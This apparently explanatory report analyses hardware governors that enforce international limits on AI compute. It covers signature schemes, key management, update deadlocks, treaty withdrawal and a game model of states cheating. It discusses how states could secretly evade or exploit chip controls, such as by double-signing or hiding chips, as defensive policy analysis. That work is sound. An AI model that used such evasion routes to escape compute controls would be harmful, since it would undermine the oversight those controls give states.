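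The part that compares the two governors' outputs would still need a trusted enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. The comparing part could be very simple, so both sides could examine it thoroughly.

Honest disagreements between the two governors might be a bigger problem. Cedar's model and its production program once measured the length of a text differently because one counted bytes and the other counted characters. They also disagreed about which internet addresses were valid. Two governors that rounded FLOP differently would lock a chip during lawful work. Encryption normally uses random numbers, and two governors that chose them separately would never produce matching outputs. Aarne and Petrie leave such details open.

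Matching outputs also don't protect against shared mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Because any mismatch locks the chip, either bloc could also shut down the other's data centres by making its own governor give a wrong answer. A state that feared a kill switch might find this worse than a single governor it had inspected carefully.

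Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give the builder a strong reason to make them secure. They don't recommend this for governors, because the building bloc could leave a flaw that lets it restrict the other's chips.

### The cost of checking every update

The states would have to repeat part of this work for each update, and how much they repeat would depend on what changed. The seL4 team recorded how long it took to repair its proof after different kinds of change, and those times are a rough guide for a governor's firmware.

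| Change | What a state would recheck | Evidence on effort |
|---|---|---|
| A new limit within a preset range | The number, and the test cases near it | No new proof, if the old one covers the whole range |
| A new rule in a policy language | The difference between the old and new rules | Cedar's tool can find differences in well under a second, but people must judge them |
| A small, separate firmware feature | The new code and its specification | seL4: a day to write, less than a person-week to prove |
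| A change to a basic feature | Every part that relied on the old behaviour | seL4: under 5% of the code, about one person-year |
| A large new feature | Most of the system | seL4: 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Repairing the proof after a change to one basic feature would take about a person-year of work, or a full quarter for four specialists. They would have to start before the quarter began to leave the states any time to review the result. Proof work on a complete governor would take far more work. Caliptra's core firmware has 37,000 lines, about four times as many as seL4. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its proof and estimated that a repeat effort would take 6. Scaling those figures in proportion to code size gives 26 to 47 person-years. Proofs also become harder when more parts interact, though Rust rules out some errors that the seL4 team had to exclude by proof.

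Only one party would have to produce each proof, because the others could check it by machine. Cedar's proofs, for example, take about three minutes to check. Each state would still have to read the specification for itself, and that work is harder to share with a rival.

The code would need regular security updates even if the limits stayed the same. If flaws were fixed at the rate Caliptra's developers fixed them in 2026, a quarterly update would contain about 15 security fixes. A mature governor might need fewer, because Caliptra is still under active development and the count includes some precautionary changes. If the code is public, each fix also reveals a flaw that attackers could use against chips that have not yet installed the update. States would therefore be under pressure to sign quickly, and attackers can take advantage of that pressure. In the XZ case, people using unfamiliar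 names urged Linux distributors to adopt the compromised version.

A reviewing state might also keep a flaw secret so that its intelligence agency could use it against the other side's chips, although the other side might find the flaw too and use it against the reviewing state's chips. The parties could reduce this temptation by paying independent researchers to examine the code and publish what they find.

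These costs are another reason to leave the firmware unchanged in most quarterly updates. Even then, the schedule would be tight. If rulesets expire after three months and the states take six weeks to review a new one, the engineers have to finish it about halfway through the quarter. If the reviewers then find a serious flaw in the base, the parties can delay the update to fix it, or sign the update and leave the flaw in the chips for another quarter.

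## Who signs an update, and how does a chip check the signatures?

Once a state's engineers accept an update, the state can express its consent with a digital signature, which a chip can check even if it is in a data centre with no network connection. Each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. The signer calculates a hash of the update file (32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function) and uses the private key to produce a signature from that hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

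A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key on that exact file, not that the signer read it or had domestic authority to approve it.

### Counting signatures

For k-of-n approval, the governor stores a list of *n* approvers with their public keys, and the number *k*. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check, which has five steps:

1. Calculate the hash of the firmware file.
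2. Take the signatures one at a time, and skip any from a signer who is not on the list.
3. Skip any signer already counted.
4. Check the signature against that signer's stored public key, and add one to the count if it fits.
5. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose there are seven approvers, A to G, and the governor needs five of them.

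| Signature in the file | What the governor does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts it | 1 |
| B | Accepts it | 2 |
| B again | Skips the duplicate | 2 |
| X | Skips an unknown signer | 2 |
| C, on an earlier draft | Rejects it, because the hash differs | 2 |
| D | Accepts it | 3 |
| E | Accepts it | 4 |
| F | Accepts it and installs the update | 5 |
| G | Never reaches it | 5 |

Because the governor stops at five signatures, the chip may not record everyone who consented. The parties would have to publish the full set of signatures elsewhere.

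The duplicate check also compares signers' names, not their keys. If a mistake in the list gave one key two names, its holder would count twice. In 2020 the developers of The Update Framework, an open-source system for distributing software securely, fixed a similar flaw that counted several signatures from one key separately, so one key holder could have met the threshold alone.

### Splitting one key among several holders

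With a threshold signature, the chip checks one signature against one public key, so it does not need to count signers. At least *k* of the *n* key holders must cooperate to produce a valid signature. The method builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Here is a toy version in which any two of three states can recover a secret. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17 (real systems use a number with dozens of digits). The secret is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

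*f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x*

State 1 receives *f*(1) = 11, state 2 receives *f*(2) = 15, and state 3 receives *f*(3) = 19, which leaves 2. Two points fix a line, so any two states can work out where it starts:

- States 1 and 2 calculate 2 × 11 − 15 = 7.
- States 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 15 − 2 × 2 = 41, which leaves 7.

One share reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16, some slope would have given state 1 the number 11. For a higher threshold *k*, the dealer uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

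Rival states would not accept a dealer who knows the secret. In distributed key generation, each state draws its own line and sends the other states their points on it. If the three lines are 3 + 2*x*, 9 + *x* and 12 + *x*, state 1's points are 5, 10 and 13. They add up to 28, which is 11 modulo 17, the same share as before. The secret is the sum of the three starting points (24, which is 7 modulo 17), but each state knows only its own starting point.

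The states must also be able to sign without putting the secret back together, since whoever assembled it could then sign alone. Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, make this easy because their last step is simple arithmetic:

*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

Here *s* is the private key, *r* is a random number that the signer uses once, and *c* is a number calculated mainly from the file. Suppose *c* is 3. State 1 picks the random number 4 and calculates 4 + 3 × 2 × 11 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17. State 2 picks 6 and calculates 6 − 3 × 15 = −39, which leaves 12. The two parts add up to 14. A single signer with the private key 7 and the random number 10 would get 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which also leaves 14.

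FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force specified in RFC 9591 in 2024, is a full protocol of this kind. In the first round of messages, each signer commits to its random numbers. In the second, each signer sends its part of the signature to a coordinator, which adds the parts together. If a chosen signer drops out or sends a wrong part, the attempt fails and the others have to start again, although they can identify who sent the wrong part. The RFC describes how a dealer can create the key shares and leaves distributed key generation to other specifications. FROST produces an ordinary Schnorr signature, so a chip that can already check one needs no new code.

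### Which method suits a treaty

| | Separate signatures, k of n | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | Which states signed | At least *k* holders cooperated, without names |
| Stored on the chip | *n* public keys and *k* | One public key |
| How states sign | Alone, even weeks apart | Together, in rounds of messages |
| Replacing a signer | Every chip needs a new list | The holders make new shares and the chips stay as they are |

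Separate signatures seem better for rival states because they show who signed. A government that approved a limit would want proof that the others approved it too, and one that opposed it would not want to be suspected of signing.

Replacing a signer is also safer with a list of keys than with shares of one key. When holders reshare a key to expel a member, the public key stays the same. The old shares still work if their holders kept copies, so *k* former holders could go on signing updates that every chip would accept. With a list, an expelled state can no longer help sign updates for a chip once that chip installs the new list.

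Threshold signatures fit better inside a state or bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Those states could share a single key and decide among themselves how many must agree, and the chip would count one signature for the bloc.

Neither method records a refusal. Anyone can show a signature to prove that a state signed, but Petrie and Aarne think proving that a state did *not* sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the state's private key. A state that wants its objection on record can sign a statement of refusal, which the chips would ignore.

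### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Someone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from a Schnorr public key and then sign any ruleset alone. AI chips may stay in use for years, so Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures.

NIST standardised two main kinds of quantum-resistant signature in 2024. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about grids of points called lattices. At its middle security level, a public key takes 1,952 bytes and a signature 3,309. Seven stored keys and five signatures would take about 30 kilobytes, which is little for a governor that holds months of logs. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand better, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes. Older hash-based schemes have smaller signatures, but each part of the private key may sign only once, and a signer who reuses a part can make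 forgery possible. A treaty that needs a few signatures a year could ask each state for both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one, so that breaking one scheme would not be enough to forge a state's approval.

Threshold versions of ML-DSA are harder because the numbers in a signature must stay small, and the multipliers that combine shares (the 2 and −1 in the toy example) become very large in real systems. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes one remedy that hides them under random noise. That remedy makes signatures about five times larger, around 17 kilobytes, and ordinary ML-DSA software can't check them. For thresholds between 9 and 32, no earlier scheme combined standard size, practical success rates and compatibility. An agreement with a handful of approvers would be below that range.

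*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a scheme for any number of parties whose signatures pass an unmodified ML-DSA check. Its security proof holds only for a limited number of signatures per key. Kao and Chang also prove that in one class of compatible schemes, an attacker can recover the key after about 2^30 (roughly a billion) signatures.

Four updates a year would never approach that limit. But Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes that each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip should need its own licence, valid only for a random number that the block has just generated. In the paper's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day. That is 2 billion signatures a day, so a single key would reach the limit in about 13 hours.

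NIST has begun to collect threshold schemes but has not standardised any. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites submissions, starting with compulsory previews. In the January round, 23 teams submitted 26 previews, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026). They included Mithril, a threshold ML-DSA scheme announced in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*. NIST scheduled 24 more talks for a third round in September and October. Full submissions will need a specification, open-source code and test results, and the process is meant to produce reference material. NIST's own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022. A treaty drafted in the next few years could therefore have chips count separate ML-DSA signatures using standardised parts, while a threshold version would rely on schemes that cryptographers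 have had little time to attack.

### How many votes block an update

Aarne and Petrie prefer to have a few major states or blocs as approvers and to require all of them to sign an update. Any one of them can then veto a change, so the rules change only when they all agree about a risk, but each added approver slows decisions.

The alternative is a vote in which states may hold different numbers of votes and an update needs *k* of *n*. Under this system, a state with *v* votes can block an update alone only if the rest fall short of the threshold:

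*n* − *v* < *k*, so *v* must be at least *n* − *k* + 1

Aarne and Petrie say a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block an update, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass it. That is one vote too few. If there are 100 votes and an update needs 75 to pass, a state with 25 votes can't block it, because the others have the 75 they need. The state would need 26 votes, or the threshold would have to be 76.

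The next table uses an invented distribution of 100 votes, with 25 each for the United States and China, 20 for the European Union and 30 for everyone else.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | The United States and China together |
| 67 | 34 | Any two of the three largest |
| 76 | 25 | The United States or China alone |
| 100 | 1 | Every voter |

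A state that cannot block an update risks having other states use one against it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a majority that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either over a political dispute or to make a leading developer share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But some states might like a system in which a supermajority can restrain a single power, particularly if they don't know which state will be ahead.

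Adding members can also remove a veto if the threshold stays the same. If new members add 10 votes to the existing 100 and the threshold stays at 76, blocking takes 35 votes instead of 25, and the United States and China each lose their veto. A treaty should express the threshold relative to the total, or name the states whose signature is always necessary.

The two approaches can be equivalent. In the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The result is the same if each permanent member has seven votes, each of the other ten has one, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45 votes to pass. In practice, though, a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution through. A governor would treat both an abstention and a refusal as a missing signature, unless the parties defined a signed abstention that it could recognise.

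### Separate keys for separate powers

The parties could follow Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that smaller changes should need fewer signatures. With seven equal approvers, they might choose these numbers:

| Change | Signatures needed | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| List of approvers, or the thresholds themselves | 7 | 1 |
| Firmware | 6 | 2 |
| Rules in the policy language | 5 | 3 |
| A limit within its preset range | 4 | 4 |

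The top row has to be the strictest because if four states could change the list of approvers, they could remove the other three and then make any change they wanted. The governor must also determine the type of change by checking what the file would overwrite. If it relied on a label in the file, four states could label new firmware as a parameter change.

The Update Framework similarly divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The root role lists the keys for every role, the targets role signs the software itself, the snapshot role signs a list of versions that belong together, and the timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement identifying the newest list. Developers can keep the root keys offline because they rarely need them. The timestamp key has to stay on a connected computer, but a thief who stole only that key could not install malicious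 software and could at most hide newer versions until the other signatures expired.

Developers can change the root keys only with enough signatures from both the old set and the new one, and each device applies the changes in order. Chips would need the same procedure. A chip that spent two years in a warehouse might have only the first list of approvers, and it would have to install the second before it could check signatures from the third.

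### The keys to the internet's address book

The closest working precedent for a shared signing key on this scale is in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers check that nobody has forged the answers, and every check leads back to one root key pair. The checking software must hold the root public key, much as a governor must hold the approvers' keys.

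ICANN, an American non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates the root key through an affiliate and signs with it at ceremonies that outsiders attend. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules. The private key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. The device works only when three of seven crypto officers have inserted their credentials. None of the officers may work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. The policy publishes the PIN for all their smartcards, 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes, the cards and the witnesses. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them together can recover it.

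Computers that check DNSSEC receive one ordinary signature and cannot verify that three officers were present. The device and the procedure enforce the quorum, and the public relies on the officers' testimony that the ceremony was correct. A treaty between rivals would need chips that count the signatures themselves, because one organisation's device would otherwise hold the whole key. In 2008 the US government published an alternative, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several operators would each have held a share of the root key, but ICANN became the sole operator.

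The root key has changed twice. ICANN postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because many systems did not seem to have the new key. The second came on 11 October 2026, 21 months after ICANN published the new key, signed with the old one. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that software that updates automatically trusts a new root key only after seeing it for at least 30 days, so an attacker with a stolen key would have to control the system for more than a month. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN said on 15 October that the change had gone to plan. ICANN also said it had reports of some affected systems and was assessing whether the change was the cause. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

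Chips could copy the waiting period that DNS uses for new keys. If a new list of approvers took effect only after 30 days, the other states would have time to notice a change they had not agreed to. Chips could not copy the DNS fallback, which lets an operator who missed a key change install the new key by hand. A governor has to refuse keys installed by hand, because otherwise the chip's owner could choose the signers. A chip that missed a change and could not obtain the missing lists would therefore be stuck with its old list of approvers.

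### Two versions at the same time

A chip can count an update's signatures correctly and still be unable to detect what else the approvers have signed. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could exploit this. To keep chips running when negotiations fail, the parties might let a fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current ruleset. If all the approvers then signed a stricter ruleset, one state could secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. Those chips would keep applying the looser rules, and they could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

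Suppose the new ruleset needs signatures from *k* of the *n* approvers and the extension needs *e*. For both to pass, at least *k* + *e* − *n* states would have to cheat by signing both. With seven approvers, if an update needs all seven signatures and an extension needs one, a single state is enough. If an extension needed four signatures, four states would have to sign both. But raising *e* also makes it easier for a group to hold up everyone else's chips by refusing to sign an extension.

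Remote attestation would reveal the old version on any chip the owner let others check. But a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Petrie and Aarne also describe operating licences that specify the oldest version a chip may run. These would stop the hidden chips when their current licences ran out, as long as the state could not sign new licences by itself.

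A public log would act earlier, before a chip accepts an update. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The parties could keep a list of signed updates that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, and governors would reject any update without proof that it was on the list. With a million entries, the proof would take about 640 bytes, and a chip could check it offline. The log's operator could show different lists to different chips, so several states would have to countersign each new version of the list. A secret extension would then need their help. But refusing to countersign would give a state a second way to veto an update.

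Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a governed device of the same kind that receives the updates. The device would number every signature and would not sign two conflicting updates. If a state secretly signed number 42, its next published signature would be number 43, and the others would see the gap. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

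Backups make this harder. A state that copied its key to a backup device would have two counters and could sign two different updates as number 42. Operators of the Ethereum blockchain, which fines participants for signing conflicting blocks, have accidentally lost money after running a backup machine with the same key. A safer design would give the backup device its own key and have the governor count signatures per state. The two devices would still need a common record of what each had signed.

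### Stolen and lost keys

A thief needs *k* keys to forge an update. Losing *n* − *k* + 1 keys, the same number needed to block one update, makes all future updates impossible. Requiring all *n* signatures therefore protects best against theft and worst against loss. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing the ability to update is about 6% a year if three approvers must all sign, and about 0.03% if five of seven must sign.

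A state can reduce its own risk by splitting its key among several offices, for example so that any three of five can sign. The offices can also refresh their shares regularly without changing the public key. A thief would then have to collect three shares from the same period, provided the offices had destroyed the old ones.

Petrie would protect signing keys against loss with encrypted backups in several places, and against theft with quorums, hardware security modules and different keys for different batches of chips. Separate batch keys limit the damage from one theft, but with 20 batches and five signers, each update would need 100 signatures. Petrie's security blocks also have the public keys built into the circuit, so nobody can alter them after manufacture, even to replace them after a theft. A governor with an updatable list of keys could drop a stolen key once enough of the other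 approvers had signed the change. If the change required unanimous approval, the state whose key was stolen would also have to sign, and it would need a spare key registered in advance to show that the request came from its government and not from the thief.

IANA's rules for the root key are a useful model for the routine work. If the chain of custody breaks while a new key is in transit to the secure sites, staff must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Every holder of a recovery share must prove each year that they still have it. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA also changed its policy so that in an emergency it can create signatures further in advance than usual and lock them away. Treaty parties could likewise sign extensions of the current ruleset in advance and lock them away, but anyone who stole them could keep chips on old rules without stealing a key.

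A state could also falsely claim that its key was stolen if it regretted an approval or was caught signing a secret extension. The signature would look the same whether or not the key had been stolen. The parties could require states to report a lost or stolen key within a few days and treat every signature made before the report as genuine, but they would need the public log, or another trusted record of dates, to establish which signatures came before the report.

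## What happens when the signers disagree or one leaves?

A chip will accept any update that carries enough signatures, but an owner who dislikes the new rules can choose not to install it. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary installation is enough if the chips only report on their work, because each report shows which ruleset was in force. Chips that enforce a limit need a way to make owners install updates. If the parties lowered a cap from 10^26 to 5×10^25 FLOP, the developers planning the largest runs would have the most reason to keep the old ruleset.

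Designers make each chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The signers can't rely on sending a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the message. Petrie points out that chips in unknown, shielded places without an internet connection would never receive it.

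### Permission that runs out

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, and the governor tracks it with an on-board clock. If the owner hasn't installed a valid successor before the update expires, the chip locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset. The lifetime might be one month while the firmware is new, then longer, and shorter again if AI development speeds up.

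The operating licences described earlier, which expire and specify the oldest version a chip may run, would also force owners to update. If a chip runs version 7 when the parties release version 8, its next licence sets version 8 as the minimum, and the governor blocks the chip until the owner installs version 8. A ruleset is normally the same for everyone, but a licence can apply to a single chip, so whoever issues licences could shut down a particular owner's chips.

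The longer a permission lasts, the longer an owner can ignore a new rule. In three months, the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier examples could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP, three times a limit of 10^26. With one-month permissions, it could perform about 10^26. Shorter permissions are more work for operators, especially in data centres with no outside connection. For such data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so that licences could enter without any data leaking out.

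A state could also delay an update on its own chips until its rivals had installed theirs, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. If each new ruleset took effect on the day the old one expired, all chips would switch together, but an urgent security fix could not wait for that date.

### One deadlock under five designs

The effect of a disagreement depends on what the chips do when a ruleset expires. In a hypothetical example, three blocs must all sign each update, and the current ruleset expires on 31 March. Bloc A wants a lower cap on training runs because it has evidence that smaller runs are dangerous. Bloc B refuses to sign, and bloc C would accept either cap.

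Without an extension, every governed chip in all three blocs locks down on 1 April. The bloc that can best endure a shutdown can therefore demand concessions from the others. If B has secretly found a way around the governors on its own chips, it can refuse to sign and keep running them after its rivals' data centres stop.

If one approver is enough to extend the current rules, B can sign an extension and the chips keep running under the old cap. No bloc can shut down the others, but whoever prefers the current rules wins every disagreement. An approver can also easily extend an old ruleset in secret after signing a new one, which is the double-signing problem described earlier.

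If B had escaped the rules, it could no longer stop its rivals' chips, but it could keep them bound by the rules. Once A and C discovered the escape, they would want to lift their own cap to keep up, but they would need B's signature to do so. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make enforced rulesets unacceptable to many major states.

**Extension by a majority.** Two of the three blocs must sign an extension, so C decides whether the old ruleset continues. Any two blocs can pressure the third by refusing to sign. Their own chips would lock down too, unless they signed an extension privately and shared it only with each other. The public log of updates would prevent private extensions if chips accepted only those that appeared on it.

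A state that had escaped the rules would need a partner to shut down a rival, though it could still veto any loosening of the rules. Some people might welcome the leverage a majority rule creates. Aarne and Petrie mention that a group could use this leverage to insist on more safety or a fairer sharing of benefits.

On 1 April the chips fall back to a simple, permanent set of baseline rules. These might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, and allow chips to run specific models that authorities have already signed as safe. A hospital could keep using an approved model, but large training runs would stop.

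Refusing to sign would then do much less damage and give a bloc less leverage. States might even give up their veto, since an outvoted state could return to the baseline. But major states would probably not accept an indefinite halt to their most advanced research. If B had escaped, its rivals would keep their everyday services while B alone trained large models.

The parties could give every signer a veto and let AI development stop whenever they disagree, because its risks affect all of them. This is more practical if research chips are separate from those that run finished models, so that finished models could keep running under baseline rules. States that are behind in AI would gain the most leverage, since they could threaten a halt unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. A state that had escaped the limits would also benefit, because its refusal to sign would look like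 ordinary bargaining.

In all five designs, an approver that has escaped the rules can still block the others from loosening theirs. The parties could let the remaining approvers lift the restrictions once they had proof of an escape. But the parties would have to agree on what counts as proof, and two blocs could use that rule to free themselves on a pretext.

### Limits on the signers

Besides deadlocking, the approvers could agree on an abusive rule, such as one requiring every owner to report what each chip is doing. The original flexHEG idea was to prevent this with rules about future rules, which would make the governor reject any update that added a backdoor, a kill switch or a duty to "phone home" to an authority.

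The governor would need an exact definition of each of these terms, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could have one. A ban on the chip sending data out would not be enough, because an update could still force owners to report. It could make the chip stop unless its owner loaded a weekly certificate, which the authority would give only to owners who had handed over their records.

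A kill switch is just as hard to define, because an update lifetime already lets the signers stop a chip by not renewing its ruleset. A ban on every such method would also ban the mechanism that makes updates binding. Backdoors are hard to define because the same code can admit a legitimate approver or a spy. Whether it is a backdoor depends on who holds the key and whether the owner agreed to it, and the governor can't determine either.

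A ratchet, which allows the rules only to become looser, is easier to define because it needs only a comparison between two rulesets. Cedar's analysis tool could compare the rules, but not the firmware that supplies the facts. The parties could also create a ratchet without that comparison by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom.

Each of these protections makes flaws harder to fix.

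| Protection for owners | What happens when engineers find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Rules about future rules | Nobody can repair the permanent firmware that enforces them |
| Ratchet | A fix that unblocks lawful work passes, but one that closes a loophole does not |
| Baseline ruleset | The signers can't force a fix, and an owner can let the current ruleset expire to reach the loophole |
| Binding commitment by the owner | The flaw may remain until the commitment ends |

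Like any fixed limit, a permanent baseline would become looser as algorithms improved. Permanently approving a model is also risky, because people may discover its dangers long after its release.

As a partial remedy for unpatched chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that newer research chips could withhold advanced models from any device that can't prove it runs later firmware. Owners who wanted those models would then have a reason to install the fix.

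### When a state leaves

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows it if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a state's "supreme interests". According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), its drafters took the clause from the earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty and added requirements. A state must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and explain the events.

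The table compares notice periods, most of them from Finke's (2026) survey in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke gives the NPT's period as six months, but the treaty specifies three. The last column shows how many rulesets with a three-month lifetime would expire during each notice period.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Rulesets that expire |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months | 1 |
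| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | 1 or 2 |
| START; 2023 draft for a global compute cap | 6 months | 2 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons; MIRI draft | 12 months | 4 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | 8 |

Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match its leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that left after four months could stay ahead. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. The proposal also assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips, which an enforced ruleset would let them do.

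Legal withdrawal would not by itself change anything on governed chips. The leaving state's public key would still be in every governor, and if all approvers had to sign each update, the other parties could not remove that key without that state's signature. They could not renew their own rulesets either, unless the design allowed extensions. The leaving state would likewise need the other parties' signatures to update its own chips, so each side could shut down the other's data centres by not signing.

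The treaty would therefore need an exit procedure for the chips as well as a notice period. For example, the leaving state could sign an update that removed its key in exchange for an update that kept its chips running under agreed terms. The parties would have to draft both updates in advance, because a state in a dispute might refuse to sign either.

A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing new ones without governors. Petrie and colleagues expect this to be gradual, so the other parties would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that an agreement could deliberately keep production spread across several countries. That safeguard would weaken if one country learned to make competitive chips alone.

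Ideally, the notice period would be longer than the time a leaving state needs to build something dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits based on "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough uranium for a weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that no mature science exists for predicting improvements in AI in the same way. If the agreement only verified compliance, the breakout time could be very short, because the leaving state's chips could already run anything.

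The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is stricter. During the 12 months' notice, the leaving state would have to help certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. The other parties could still use the draft's enforcement measures against it. Few states would therefore gain much by leaving.

Formal withdrawal clauses don't prevent disputes about exit. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice ran out, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003, but many states still don't recognise that it left. Russia suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing. With governed chips, a state could similarly remain a party but refuse to sign updates.

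### When leaving would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to estimate whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. Each bloc can cooperate or secretly break the rules to try to win a race for advanced AI. When one bloc detects the other cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and the race begins.

The value of continued cooperation is 1, and *U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race. *P*(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI. *P*(*W*|*D*) is the probability that the bloc that cheats first wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cooperation holds if the expected value of cheating first is below the value of cooperating:

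*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Cooperation then holds as long as *P*(*W*|*D*) is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a bloc would need odds of almost 3 to 1 in its favour before cheating was worthwhile. The next table shows how much this threshold depends on the assumptions.

| Value of winning | Probability of catastrophe | Cooperation holds if the first cheater's chance of winning is below |
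|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.28 |

If two equal blocs detected cheating at once, each would have about a 50% chance of winning, so in the last row racing would be worthwhile even without a head start. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. It would be 2 to 10 for states that valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount they held, and near 1 for states content with their present position. The 10% risk is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because a race without any coordination would presumably be more dangerous.

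One of the paper's general conclusions is wrong. Aarne and Petrie claim that cooperation is stable whatever the first cheater's chance of winning if

*P*(doom) > 1 / *U*(*W*)

To check this, take the worst case, in which the first cheater is certain to win. With *P*(*W*|*D*) equal to 1, the inequality becomes *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) < 1, which gives

*P*(doom) > 1 − 1 / *U*(*W*)

The two conditions agree only when winning is worth 2. At 1.5, the paper's condition requires a 67% risk of catastrophe when 33% would be enough, so it is safe but too strict. Above 2, it can hold even when cheating is the better choice. If winning is worth 4 and the risk is 30%, the paper's condition holds because 30% exceeds 25%. But a bloc with a 90% chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 from cheating, more than the 1 it gets from cooperating. The 0.74 example is unaffected because it comes directly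 from the original inequality.

The model also assumes that losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic value for losing would make cheating more tempting.

A clear leader might not join at all. With an 80% chance of winning, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, slightly more than an equal agreement offers. The other bloc could make up the difference with concessions, or the leader might join anyway if it thought the race was more dangerous.

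### Verification or enforcement

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably hold together better if chips only reported prohibited work than if they blocked it. Under a verification agreement, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, because nothing restricts its chips, so the cheater's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest side must first free its own chips, and the cheater can extend its lead in the meantime.

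With the values from the main example, a 60% chance under verification would make cheating worth 0.81, and an 80% chance under enforcement would make it worth 1.08. Both percentages are illustrative. The gap would be smaller if cheating required physical work on each chip, and larger if one software flaw could unlock thousands of chips at once.

In the model, a state can break the rules whenever it wants to, but a well-built governor might make that impossible for years. Enforcement could then be more stable in practice than in the model, although neither side could rule out that the other had found a flaw in the governor.

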